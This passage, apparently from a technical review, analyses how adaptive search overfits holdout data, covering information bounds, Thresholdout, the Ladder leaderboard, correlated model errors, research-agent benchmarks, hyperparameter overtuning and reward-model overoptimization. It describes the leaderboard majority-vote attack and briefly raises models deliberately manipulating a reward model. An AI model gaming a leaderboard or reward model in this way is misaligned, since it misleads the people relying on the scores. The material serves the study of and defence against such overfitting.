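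The proof starts with a search whose choices don't depend on luck. Learning that it chose candidate A doesn't change the distribution of A's error, which still averages zero. If the chosen candidates' errors average Δ instead, learning that the search chose A shifts that distribution by Δ. Shifting a bell curve of width s by Δ produces a KL divergence of Δ²/(2s²) from the original. Averaged over everything the search might choose, this divergence can't exceed I, so Δ is at most s√(2I).

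Several earlier results follow as special cases. If the searcher picks a candidate before seeing any data, I is zero and so is the expected gap. If it keeps the highest-scoring of k equally good, independent candidates, each is equally likely to win, so I is ln k and the bound becomes s√(2 ln k), the shortcut from the section on search budgets. If one candidate really is better, the winner is easier to predict and I falls. For example, if one candidate in a thousand wins 95% of the time and the rest share the remaining 5% equally, I is about 0.54 nats instead of 6.9, and the bound is 1.0s instead of 3.7s. Russo and Zou simulated 1,000 candidates of which one was truly better. As its advantage grew from one to four standard deviations of the noise, both the information and the gap fell.

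Using the data to choose a candidate biases the reported score only if the choice carries information about the errors in the reported scores. A biologist might measure thousands of molecules in the blood, keep the one that varies most between patients and report its average level. This choice depends heavily on the data, but for normally distributed measurements the sample mean is independent of the sample variance, so the reported average is unbiased.

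The majority vote uses only whether each sheet scored above or below 50%, which is one bit per score. The searcher filled in the sheets by coin flip, so the sheets themselves contain no information about the labels. For 1,000 scores, I is therefore at most 1,000 bits, or 693 nats. With s = 0.5 points, the bound is 0.5 × √(2 × 693) = 18.6 points. The vote achieves 10 points, a little more than half the bound for any method that uses 1,000 one-bit answers.

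Exact scores carry more information. The labels of 10,000 cats and dogs amount to 10,000 bits if each label is a fair coin flip, and the exact score of a random answer sheet carries about 7.7 bits, so about 1,300 exact scores could contain the entire answer key. Erdős and Rényi showed in 1963 that on the order of n/log n scores are enough to recover all n labels, which is close to this estimate, but the majority vote discards most of the information in the scores.

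The mutual-information bound limits the average gap, but a small average still allows a rare, very large gap. A 2015 bound from Dwork and colleagues, based on description length, limits the chance of such a gap. Suppose that everything the searcher has learned from the holdout fits into b bits. Those bits can take at most 2^b values, each leading to one final candidate. If each of these candidates, considered before the holdout is drawn, has at most a β chance of a large gap, then the candidate the search returns has at most a 2^b × β chance. This holds regardless of the searcher's honesty, skill or method. For 1,000 bits and 10,000 examples, the gap is below 18.7 points with 99% probability.

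### Releasing less information per answer

If the gap depends on how much information the evaluator releases, releasing less can reduce it. Dwork and colleagues proposed an algorithm called Thresholdout, which controls the analyst's access to the holdout but lets her examine the training set freely. When she submits a classifier, Thresholdout compares its accuracy on the two sets. If the accuracies differ by less than a threshold with random noise added, it returns the training accuracy. She could have calculated that herself, so she learns only that the two roughly agree. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout accuracy with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget, and it stops answering when the budget runs out.

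An analyst who seldom overfits the training set can ask very many questions, because most answers reveal almost nothing about the holdout. When the researchers repeated their experiment on pure noise with a threshold of 4 points, the analyst no longer overfitted the holdout, though the reported accuracy could be off by up to 4 points. In a second version, 20 of the 10,000 attributes were related to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

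The theory doesn't cover the settings that produced these results. The proofs require much larger holdouts. By the paper's formulas, it takes about 7 million examples to validate 1,000 classifiers to within 5 points with 95% confidence and a budget of one overfitted answer. By the standard argument, 1,000 fixed classifiers need about 2,100. The researchers say the values in the proof are not meant for direct use.

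The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's algorithm for competition leaderboards, compares each new submission with the entrant's best score so far. If the new score is higher by at least a set margin, the Ladder releases it, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best score. It uses no training set and adds no noise. An entrant whose best score is 51% and who then submits a coin-flip sheet that scores 50.3% learns only that the sheet didn't beat 51% by the margin, so most of the sheets contribute nothing to a vote.

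Suppose an entrant makes 200 submissions to a holdout of 10,000 examples, with a margin of one point, and at most ten of them improve the score. A record of which submissions improved takes about 54 bits, and the ten released scores add about 67, while the exact scores of all 200 could take almost 2,700. By the description-length calculation, the largest gap that can occur with more than 1% probability is about 30 points if every exact score is released, and under 7 if only the improvements are. Researchers have since tried a more extreme version on AI agents, which receive a single bit after each attempt.

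The Ladder's error is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k submissions and n holdout examples, so it grows very slowly with the number of submissions. Because of the cube root, halving the guaranteed error takes about eight times as many examples, instead of the four times a square root would require. Blum and Hardt proved that no leaderboard can guarantee an error below order √(log k / n), even if entrants choose their submissions in advance. The Ladder avoids Hardt and Ullman's limit because it only has to report the best score accurately, not the score of every submission.

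A competition organiser may not know what margin to set, so Blum and Hardt provide a version of the Ladder that chooses its own. It releases a new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. They modified the vote attack to work better against this version, but the resulting bias was still no larger than the best of k random sheets would produce by luck. They also replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition on photograph quality. The rankings hardly changed, and the few swaps among the top ten were not statistically significant. That competition had shown little overfitting, so the replay is evidence that the Ladder does little harm to an ordinary contest, while the evidence that it prevents overfitting comes from the simulated attack.

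The guarantee assumes that each entrant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of examples needed to keep the Ladder's error below a given level grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant holds. Each extra account starts its own ladder and receives its own set of scores.

### How far an ordinary search is from the worst case

With 200 evaluations on 10,000 two-class examples, keeping the best of 200 coin-flip sheets gives a gap of about 1.4 points, and taking their majority vote gives about 4.5. For a searcher who sees exact scores, the description-length bound is about 30 points. The budget and the holdout are the same in all three cases, so we can't use the worst-case bound to predict how large a gap an ordinary search will have. We can conclude only that a gap larger than about 30 points is very unlikely.

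Most searchers are also looking for a real result, and Russo and Zou describe the typical analyst as much less adversarial than the worst case. Most searchers also can't control their candidates precisely enough to carry out the vote attack, which requires choosing the answer to every photograph separately. An engineer who changes a learning rate alters thousands of answers at once and can't choose which. Human researchers have rarely come close to overfitting as much as the worst-case bounds allow, and Feldman and colleagues observe that the holdout method would be much less useful if those bounds described normal practice.

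Many searchers also use their scores much as the Ladder does. Blum and Hardt suggest that an analyst is in effect running their algorithm if they consult the holdout only to check whether the latest model scores well above the previous best, even when the evaluator returns exact scores. Such a search may adapt hundreds of times and still overfit less than the vote, which adapts once. But the protection disappears if the searcher starts to combine models according to small differences in score.

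In principle, measuring I would replace the worst case with a figure for a particular search. This is feasible for a fully specified procedure. Russo and Zou estimated I for least-angle regression, a method that adds variables to a model one at a time, by rerunning it on resampled data, and the estimate rose and fell with the actual bias. When a person reads each score and then thinks of the next candidate, the search can't easily be rerun thousands of times on fresh holdouts. We can count the bits the searcher received, but most of them may never have influenced the final choice. Even an exact value of I gives only an upper limit on the gap. A search that used one candidate's luck to choose among other, unrelated candidates would have a high I and no gap. Another approach is to assume constraints on the analyst. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries*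 credits Zrnic and Hardt (2019) with better bounds under certain constraints of this kind.

Adaptivity hardly matters for some searches. If the searcher must return one of 1,000 models trained before it saw any scores, the mutual information I between its choice and the holdout is at most ln 1,000, however it uses the scores to choose what to evaluate next. The expected gap is then at most 1.9 points on 10,000 examples. A search that writes a new program after every score isn't limited to a fixed list, and it can put what it learned from the holdout into the program itself.

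## Does a more varied set of candidates overfit more?

If the candidates are equally good, the gap is larger when they make different mistakes on the holdout. The formula s × m(k) assumes that luck affects each candidate's score independently, but real candidates share much of their luck. For example, if the holdout happens to contain many easy photographs, every classifier's score goes up, and none gains an advantage over the others.

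Suppose the errors of any two candidates have correlation r, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. Each error then has a shared part with standard deviation s√r and a private part with standard deviation s√(1−r). The shared part is the same for every candidate and averages zero over possible holdouts, so it adds nothing to the average gap. The search keeps the candidate with the largest private part, which gives

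expected gap = s × √(1−r) × m(k).

For 1,000 equally good candidates and a noise of 0.5 points, the results are:

| Correlation, r | Expected gap in points | Effective number of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 56 |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 30 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 4 |

The *effective number of candidates* is the number of independent candidates that would produce the same gap as the actual ones. At r = 0.9, a search over a thousand candidates overfits only as much as a search over four independent ones, and ten thousand candidates are equivalent to only five or six. Counting evaluations can badly overstate how much a search has overfitted if most of its candidates are small edits of one another.

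Correlation lowers the average gap but doesn't make any single score more accurate. At r = 0.9, the shared part of the error has a standard deviation of 0.47 points, so all thousand scores can easily be half a point too high together. Anyone who needs to know the winner's accuracy still needs a large holdout.

### How similar real models are

When a test marks each answer right or wrong, we can calculate r from the candidates' answers. Take two models with the same accuracy p, and let d be their disagreement rate, the fraction of examples that only one of them gets right. Then r = 1 − d/(2p(1−p)). Two independent models that are each 90% accurate would disagree on 18% of examples, so if they disagree on only 9%, r is 0.5. Putting this into the gap formula gives √(d/(2n)) × m(k) for a holdout of n examples. For equally accurate models, the disagreement rate, the size of the holdout and the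 number of candidates are therefore enough to predict the gap.

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, measured this kind of agreement among 66 ImageNet classifiers. They counted two models as agreeing on a photograph if both were right or both were wrong. The 2,145 pairs agreed on 85% of photographs on average, whereas models with the same accuracies but independent mistakes would have agreed on 62%. Given the average accuracy of 75.6%, this difference implies a correlation of about 0.6 between two models' mistakes. With that correlation, 66 equally accurate models would have overfitted about as much as nine independent ones.

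The researchers also calculated how many models, fixed in advance, someone could test on ImageNet's 50,000 photographs and still be 95% sure that every score was within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. The standard calculation allows 257,397 models. Taking the 85% agreement into account raises the limit about fourfold, to roughly a million. The gain in accuracy is small, because under the standard calculation, testing four times as many models would widen the margin only from 1 point to about 1.05.

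The fourfold figure uses only the agreement between pairs of models. Mania and colleagues also tried a stronger assumption, that all models get the same easy photographs right and err independently on the rest. This raises the limit to about 100 million models. All 66 real models were right on 27.8% of the photographs, so they do share an easy set. But they were also all wrong on 4.7%, so their errors on the rest aren't independent. Mania and colleagues argue that this extra agreement probably makes the true limit even higher.

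Models from automated searches on CIFAR-10 were about as similar to one another as the ImageNet models. One search for good network designs used earlier results to choose what to try next. Twenty of its designs, picked at random, averaged 96.8% accuracy and agreed on 97.5% of photographs. That percentage is much higher than on ImageNet because highly accurate models agree on most photographs simply by both being right. The implied correlation is again about 0.6.

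If the photograph agent's 200 equally good models had this correlation of 0.6, its best score would average about 90.5% instead of 90.8%. The same correlation would also explain part of the shortfall in the experiment by Fregonara and colleagues. The measured differences there were a quarter to a half of the predictions for independent, equally good models, and a correlation of 0.6 would reduce those predictions to 63% of their original size. The rest of the shortfall would have to come from real differences in quality, unless the models were even more alike.

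The correlation formula covers only searches that return one of the candidates they scored, so it doesn't cover the majority vote of coin flips, which uses the scores to build a new candidate. Mania and colleagues extend their bound to adaptive searches, but the new bound is an improvement only if every model the searcher might have submitted, for any scores it might have received, falls into one of a few groups of similar models. They measured agreement only among models that people or programs had produced, so we don't know whether real adaptive searches meet this condition.

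These measurements are from 2019 and cover only image classifiers, but later work finds that language models' errors are also strongly correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more correlated errors, even across different companies and designs. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. The gap formula depends only on whether models are wrong on the same questions, because a wrong answer lowers a model's score equally whether or not it matches another model's. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, using a measure that adjusts for chance agreement.

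*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of hard-to-know quantities. Two models' average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures that give less weight to extreme cases. The errors in two single answers had a correlation of 0.91 if the answers came from the same model and 0.59 if they came from different models. This suggests that a search could make its candidates more varied by drawing them from several models. The evidence is indirect because these are errors in numerical estimates, while a search usually scores different programs rather than repeated answers to one question.

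Human candidates may be more varied than model-generated ones. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three language models had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, while the paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. If those figures applied to candidates on a holdout, the gap would be almost twice as large for human candidates as for the same number of model-generated ones. The comparison is only suggestive, because the human figures come from an earlier study and forecasters can share errors just because they face the same surprising outcomes.

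### Different code can give the same answers

Variety in code or ideas affects the gap only if it changes which examples the candidates get right. If an agent changes only the random seed, the code stays almost identical and the idea stays the same, but the retrained network will get some different photographs right. Models that look quite different can also make nearly the same mistakes. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes models of Californian house prices that each lacked a different input, such as the number of rooms or the local population. Their errors were still strongly correlated because the inputs they shared contained most of the information about price.

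A researcher can measure r for a search by saving each candidate's answers and comparing them. Studies of AI research agents more often measure how much the candidates' code varies.

### Six research agents on 18 tasks

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports code variety and the gap between validation and test scores for six AI research agents. The tasks cover 18 machine-learning problems, such as learning from very few labels or defending a model against poisoned training data. Each agent attempted every task three times, for a total of 324 runs, with up to 100 experiments per run. All six used the same language model, GPT-5.4, and the same code editor, so they differed mainly in how they chose what to try next. The agents saw only validation scores. At the end of each run, the benchmark tested the program with the best validation score once on separate data.

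To measure variety, the researchers used a neural network to turn each program into a list of numbers that reflects its structure. They grouped programs with very similar lists into clusters and divided the number of clusters by the number of working programs. They also calculated spread, the average distance of a run's programs from their centre. The gap is the difference between the improvement on validation data and the improvement on test data, expressed as a percentage of the task's scale.

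| Agent | Clusters per 100 programs | Spread | Validation-test gap, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 8.0 | 10.9 | 4.5 |
| The AI Scientist v1 | 6.3 | 23.7 | 3.6 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 4.7 | 28.4 | 2.5 |
| AIRA | 4.1 | 14.6 | 4.0 |
| AIDE | 3.6 | 16.2 | 2.7 |
| Autoresearch | 3.4 | 23.4 | 3.3 |

OpenEvolve, which evolves several populations of programs, has the most clusters and the largest gap. The AI Scientist v2 has the smallest gap. It searches a tree of programs and usually branches from the best one so far. At first sight, the table suggests that variety increases overfitting.

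The evidence for this is weak. The rank correlation between the number of clusters and the gap is only 0.49, and with six agents, unrelated rankings would produce a correlation at least that far from zero more than a third of the time. Without OpenEvolve, it falls to 0.1. The other measure of variety, spread, gives the opposite result: its rank correlation with the gap is −0.77. OpenEvolve has the most clusters but the lowest spread, because it tries many slightly different programs close to the original.

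The result also changes with the type of task. Zou and colleagues divided the tasks into two groups of nine. In the first group, the agents' changes produced large gains relative to how much they altered the code, while in the second, gains were harder to find. The rank correlation between clusters and gap is about 0.2 in the first group and −0.6 in the second. Gaps were also several times larger in the first group, where there was more improvement to measure, so those tasks dominate the averages in the table.

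The researchers ignore the sign of the gap, which makes it an imperfect measure of overfitting. A program that improves by 14 points on validation data and 10 on test data has a gap of 4, but so does one that improves by 10 on validation data and 14 on test data, which doesn't look like overfitting. The gap can also be large because the test data are easier or harder than the validation data, or because both scores are noisy. The researchers also count any result below the starting program as zero improvement, so a program that gains 3 points on validation data and loses 2 on test data has a recorded gap of 3 instead of 5.

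Differences between the agents may also be partly chance. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) found that the leading agents' test improvements on the same benchmark differed little relative to the variation between repeated runs. That result concerns improvement, but three runs per task are unlikely to be enough to rank the agents reliably by how much they overfit either.

The published results of these 324 runs don't show whether more varied candidates overfit more. The runs could test the formula much better if the results included signed gaps and the correlation between candidates' answers.

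### Varied candidates may include better ones

So far the formula has treated the candidates as equally good. If their true quality also varies, with standard deviation t, the signal-and-noise formulas still apply, but with s√(1−r) in place of s. Here are three searches with 100 candidates each and a noise of 0.5 points:

| Candidates | r | t | Gap | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar mistakes, similar quality | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
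| Different mistakes, similar quality | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| Different mistakes, different quality | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 2.36 |

If only the mistakes become more varied, the gap triples and the real gain shrinks, because candidates more often win through luck specific to them. If quality becomes more varied too, the gap returns almost to its original size and the real gain is six times as large. So a search that tries bold alternatives may overfit no more than one that makes small edits, provided some of the alternatives are much better than others.

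A search can't make real progress unless its candidates' answers vary somewhat. Mania and colleagues note that two models that agree on 85% of examples can differ in accuracy by at most 15 percentage points. Likewise, if every new candidate agrees with the current one on 99% of examples, no single change can improve accuracy by more than one point.

Evidence that variety helps AI agents is mixed, and some of it could reflect overfitting. In *FML-bench*, an earlier version of the benchmark with eight tasks, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2025) found that agents with a greater spread of programs improved more on several tasks. But they measured an agent's performance by its best test score over all its attempts, so more varied candidates can look better just because their luck on the test data varies more. The 2026 version chooses the program by validation score and tests it once. Over its 324 runs,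 the rank correlation with test improvement was 0.01 for clusters and 0.09 for spread, neither statistically significant. The agents and tasks also changed between versions, so the new scoring rule may not be the only reason the association weakened.

Variety in ideas may be more useful than variety in code. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) cites a finding by Audran-Reiss and colleagues (2025) that agents with more diverse ideas did better on MLE-bench, a collection of Kaggle competitions. A new idea is more likely than a reworded program to change a model's true quality, but better results don't show whether the gap between measured and true quality also grew.

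Combining models differs from picking one because their different mistakes can cancel out. Pintelas and Livieris (2026), in *GeNeX*, recommend diversity as protection against overfitting the validation set, and their system combines varied networks into one predictor. They report small gaps on four image tasks. But the system also creates its networks without using validation scores, which would reduce overfitting even if the networks were all alike.

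Choosing the combination by its validation score can bring overfitting back. *Q(D)O-ES* (2023) compares two methods that search for a combination of trained models, one of which also uses the combination's diversity to guide the search. The method that used diversity ranked better on validation data in every setting, though not significantly, and worse on test data in all settings but one. The researchers suggest that rewarding diversity gave the search another way to overfit, because a kind of diversity that helps on the validation data may not help on new data.

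## Does directed search overfit more than random search at the same budget?

Researchers have compared the two kinds of search most directly in hyperparameter tuning, where they can run both on the same problem with the same number of evaluations. The directed method is usually *Bayesian optimisation*. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far, uses it to predict the scores of untested configurations, and next tries one that is predicted to score well or whose score is very uncertain.

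Such predictions can also lead the search towards lucky configurations, but only if similar configurations share their luck. If every error were independent, the scores so far would contain no information about the luck of untested configurations. Among equally good configurations, it wouldn't matter which one the search tested next, and the gap would be s × m(k) for any method.

Suppose instead that equally good configurations fall into ten families. The noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, combining a part shared by the whole family (standard deviation 0.4) and a part specific to each configuration (0.3). A random search that tries two configurations from each family has an expected gap of about 0.9 points. A directed search that tries one from each family, then spends its other ten evaluations on the highest-scoring family, has an expected gap of about 1.0. The directed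 search usually picks a family with high shared noise, but scores within that family vary less, so it has less noise to select from. These two effects nearly cancel in this example.

### How often tuning loses what it gained

Overtuning is how far the true quality of a search's current leader falls below that of its best leader so far. To compare problems, Schneider and colleagues divide this loss by the largest true improvement of any leader over the first configuration. The photograph agent's first leader had a true accuracy of 89.8%, its best one 90.2% and its last one 89.9%. It lost 0.3 of the 0.4 points it had gained, a relative overtuning of 0.75. A value above 1 means that the search returned a configuration worse than the first one it tried.

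They reanalysed seven published collections of tuning runs, all of which used random search or a grid of configurations that can be read in random order. About 60% of runs had no overtuning, and 70% had a relative overtuning below 0.1. In about 10% it was above 1, which means tuning made true performance worse overall. These percentages exclude the 38.5% of runs in which tuning never improved true performance by at least 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the ratio is unstable when the improvement is that small.

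Overtuning varied greatly between collections, and the number of evaluations doesn't explain the differences. The longest runs, with 62,208 configurations each, showed almost no overtuning, and two other collections with well over a thousand configurations per run showed very little. Two collections with much smaller budgets (about 200 configurations per algorithm in one and 500 in the other) showed overtuning in more than half their runs. The latter included datasets with only 500 examples.

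To separate the possible causes, Schneider and colleagues took that second collection, in which earlier researchers had tried every combination of four learning algorithms, three performance measures, three dataset sizes and four validation methods. It contains 14,400 random-search runs of 500 evaluations on ten datasets. They fitted mixed models, which are regressions that estimate the effect of each factor while allowing for differences between datasets and random seeds. Their coefficients imply the following:

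| Change | Odds of any overtuning | Relative overtuning when it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| From the start of a run to 250 evaluations | about doubled | up 16% |
| From 250 to 500 evaluations | almost unchanged | up 4% |
| 5,000 examples instead of 500 | down 47% | down 34% |
| Repeated cross-validation instead of one holdout | down 38% | down 39% |

Repeated cross-validation here averages a configuration's score over 25 splits of the data, which reduces noise. The choice of learning algorithm had an even larger effect. When overtuning occurred, it was about 15 times as large for CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, as for a linear model called the elastic net. Some of that difference may arise because tuning improved CatBoost only a little, so any loss looks large relative to the gain.

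### Random search and Bayesian optimisation on the same data

The same collection includes runs of two Bayesian optimizers, HEBO and SMAC3, with 250 evaluations each. All these runs measured performance by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Here is how the final gap changed, in percentage points of AUC:

| Change | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|
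| HEBO instead of random search | +0.2 |
| SMAC3 instead of random search | +0.4 |
| Repeated cross-validation instead of one holdout | −4.4 |
| 5,000 examples instead of 500 | −4.5 |

Directed search overfit more than random search, but the effect was less than a tenth as large as that of more data or a better validation method. HEBO's increase was not statistically significant. Schneider and colleagues warn that in datasets this large, even negligible effects can be statistically significant, so the effect sizes are more informative than the significance tests.

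The larger gap did not come with a larger loss of quality. Compared with random search, the odds of any overtuning were 9% higher for HEBO and 21% higher for SMAC3, but when overtuning occurred, its relative size was 26% smaller for HEBO and 23% smaller for SMAC3. Schneider and colleagues suggest that Bayesian optimisation may be better at finding configurations that have exceptional validation scores and are also truly good, and that its statistical model may smooth out some of the noise in individual scores.

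They also calculated test regret, which is how far the selected configuration fell short of the best one evaluated in the same search. It was 0.2 points lower for HEBO than for random search, and about the same for SMAC3. This is weaker evidence for HEBO than it looks, because each search is compared only with its own configurations. A search could have low regret just because none of them was outstanding. Schneider and colleagues recommend comparing final test performance when searches follow different paths.

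The earlier studies reviewed mostly agree that directed search adds a real but modest gap between validation and test performance. Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn (2025) compared random search with SMAC3, a Bayesian optimiser, on 64 datasets. SMAC3 had the larger gap but slightly better test performance. They attributed part of the gap to picking the final winner and part to the optimiser adapting to the validation data. Larger validation sets reduced the first part, but the second could persist, and it grew with the number of evaluations. Fabris and Freitas (2019), on 17 datasets, found no significant correlation between the number of evaluations and the gap. Some older results were worse for directed search. Loughrey and Cunningham (2005) reported that genetic algorithms, which repeatedly combine and modify the best candidates, could severely overfit the validation data when choosing a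 model's input variables.

A directed search can also use its statistical model to reduce overfitting, by returning the configuration with the highest predicted score rather than the highest observed score. The prediction takes the scores of similar configurations into account, so one lucky result matters less. In a study of 118 datasets, Lévesque (2018) found that this could improve true performance. But it doesn't remove luck shared by a whole group of similar configurations, because that luck raises their predicted scores too.

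In *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations*, Witting, Yan and Viering (2026) tracked validation and test performance throughout each search. They used published results for 3,623 configurations of 23 algorithms on 51 tasks, and gave each method 200 evaluations per task. They used half of the data splits to guide the search and choose the leading configuration, and the other half to measure its test regret, which is its shortfall from the best of all 3,623 configurations. On a scale where the best configuration has a regret of 0 and the median one 100, random search averaged 19.5 over the 200 evaluations. The best directed method, which used results on other tasks to predict scores on the current one, averaged 12.2.

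Validation regret was somewhat lower than test regret for every method, but the two curves fell together. No method overfitted enough to need early stopping. Active testing, a directed method, had a slightly larger gap than the others. Three directed methods did worse than random search, with an average regret between 20 and 29, but the other directed methods found better configurations without much extra overfitting.

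Witting and colleagues' design limits how much any search could overfit, because every search must pick from a fixed list of configurations. If all 3,623 were equally good and their scores differed only by independent noise, the best of 200 random ones would have an average gap of 2.7 standard deviations of the noise. A search that always found the highest score on the list would have an average gap of 3.6, only about 30% more. They also ran a second benchmark with only 201 configurations. With 200 evaluations, every method scores nearly the whole list, so the final gaps must be almost equal. An agent that writes new programs isn't limited to a fixed list, so the results may not carry over to it.

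### KL divergence as a measure of optimizer strength

The number of evaluations is a poor scale for comparing methods that use them very differently. A training run may score thousands of answers to improve a model, which can then produce new answers without any scoring. Researchers who optimise language models therefore often measure how far the search has moved the model's outputs from what it would have produced without feedback, usually with KL divergence. For each output from the optimised model, they divide its probability under that model by its probability under the original one and take the natural logarithm. The KL divergence, in nats, is the average of these logarithms over the optimised model's outputs. If a search always returns one particular answer that the original model gives once in a thousand tries, the divergence is ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats.

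For random search there is an exact formula. In *best-of-n* sampling, a model writes n answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Take an answer that scores higher than a fraction u of the model's answers. To be picked, it must beat n − 1 others, which happens with probability u^(n−1), and it has n chances to be drawn. Best-of-n therefore makes it n × u^(n−1) times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the answers that win gives

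KL divergence = ln n − (n−1)/n.

If the scores follow a bell curve, any search that moves the model by K nats can raise its average score by at most √(2K) standard deviations. Best-of-n comes close to this limit:

| Answers, n | KL divergence in nats | Score increase | Limit for any search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.54 | 1.68 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 3.24 | 3.44 |
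| 60,000 | 10.0 | 4.28 | 4.47 |

Directed search can therefore gain very little more per nat than random search as long as the scores follow a bell curve, but it can move much further from the starting model. Best-of-n would need about 10²² answers to reach 50 nats. Reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely, can get there gradually because each adjustment builds on the last.

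### Reinforcement learning against best-of-n

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They treated its scores as the truth and called them the gold reward. They used this model to compare pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons. Then they optimised a language model from the GPT-3 family against one of the smaller models, the proxy, and measured how the gold reward changed.

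The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two curves fitted the gold reward well:

best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × ln d).

The constant α describes how much the proxy helps near the start, and β describes how quickly that benefit declines. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and proxies trained on more comparisons overfitted less. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a proxy's accuracy was hardly better than chance.

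At the same KL divergence, reinforcement learning had improved the gold reward less than best-of-n and had also overfitted less. This doesn't show that directed search is safer, because the two methods may have optimised by different amounts. Gao and colleagues explain that a model can change in ways that affect neither the proxy nor the gold reward. If training makes it write "but" instead of "however", for instance, the KL divergence rises and the quality stays the same. A small, well-aimed change, on the other hand, can matter a great deal. They therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimisation between methods, though it gives consistent trends within one method.

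The methods look much more alike when compared at the same proxy score. Reinforcement learning started with a somewhat larger gap between proxy and gold reward, but reached a higher peak gold reward than best-of-n. In this experiment, how much a search had raised the proxy score predicted overfitting better than whether the search was random or directed.

A larger language model did not overfit more either. Gao and colleagues compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger one started with better answers and had less to gain, but its gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. They also found that penalizing KL divergence during reinforcement learning raised the proxy score at a given divergence without measurably improving the gold reward, so the penalty affected the gold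 reward much as stopping training early did.

These results are four years old, and the models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves may not hold once models can.

Under the signal-and-noise formula, more searching never lowers true quality on average, so the decline in gold reward also shows that the formula doesn't describe this search. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

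### How much real gain the feedback can support

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons used to train the proxy but found no simple formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that the search may use, the largest achievable true gain grows in proportion to

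√min(log M, K).

How much a search can overfit depends on its strength or on the information in the comparisons, whichever is more limiting. A weak search can't use all the information, and once a search is strong enough to use all of it, more strength doesn't lead to more overfitting.

Their theoretical model is simple. Every possible answer has a true reward drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers suits any given prompt. Someone compares M pairs of answers before knowing which prompt will come. The search sees the results and picks an answer to the prompt. Two separate arguments limit its average gain:

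- A choice made without knowing the rewards gains nothing on average, and K nats can raise that average by at most σ√(2K). This is the same step that Russo and Zou used to bound the gap.
- The M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other answer. Even a perfect ranking therefore allows nothing better than choosing the best of about 2pM answers, which gains at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

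If 1% of answers suit a prompt, the second limit is 2.9σ with 3,000 comparisons and 4.2σ with 300,000. A hundred times as much feedback therefore raises the limit by less than 50%. The two limits are equal at 4.1 nats in the first case and 8.7 in the second. Best-of-n reaches those values at about 170 and 16,000 answers, respectively, and sampling more answers than that can't raise the limit further.

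Aouad and colleagues also prove that a search can come close to these limits. The search compares every pair in a group of about √(2M) answers to rank them, then picks the highest-ranked answer that suits the prompt. For large K and M, its gain is at least about 70% of the upper limit. Noisy comparisons lower the guaranteed gain, but it still grows at the same rate.

For their experiment they replaced the human with a reward model of 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A language model wrote 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For every proxy, the researchers looked for the number of answers at which best-of-n gave the highest true reward. They then fitted these peaks with a straight line in √log M and with three alternatives. For ten versions of the smallest proxy, each trained on a different number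 of exact comparisons, the results were:

| Peak true gain as a straight line in | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| √log M | 99.2% |
| log M | 99.0% |
| √M | 80.3% |
| M | 57.1% |

The experiment rules out growth in proportion to M or √M, but it barely distinguishes √log M from log M. Over this range log M only doubles, from 6.4 to 12.6, so the two curves have almost the same shape. When the comparisons were exact, √log M fitted the larger proxies better by a statistically significant margin. With noisy comparisons, the formula explained about 95 to 96% of the variation, and for the smallest proxy log M fitted slightly better. Each fit had a free slope and intercept, so the experiment tested the shape of the curve but not the predicted size of the gain.

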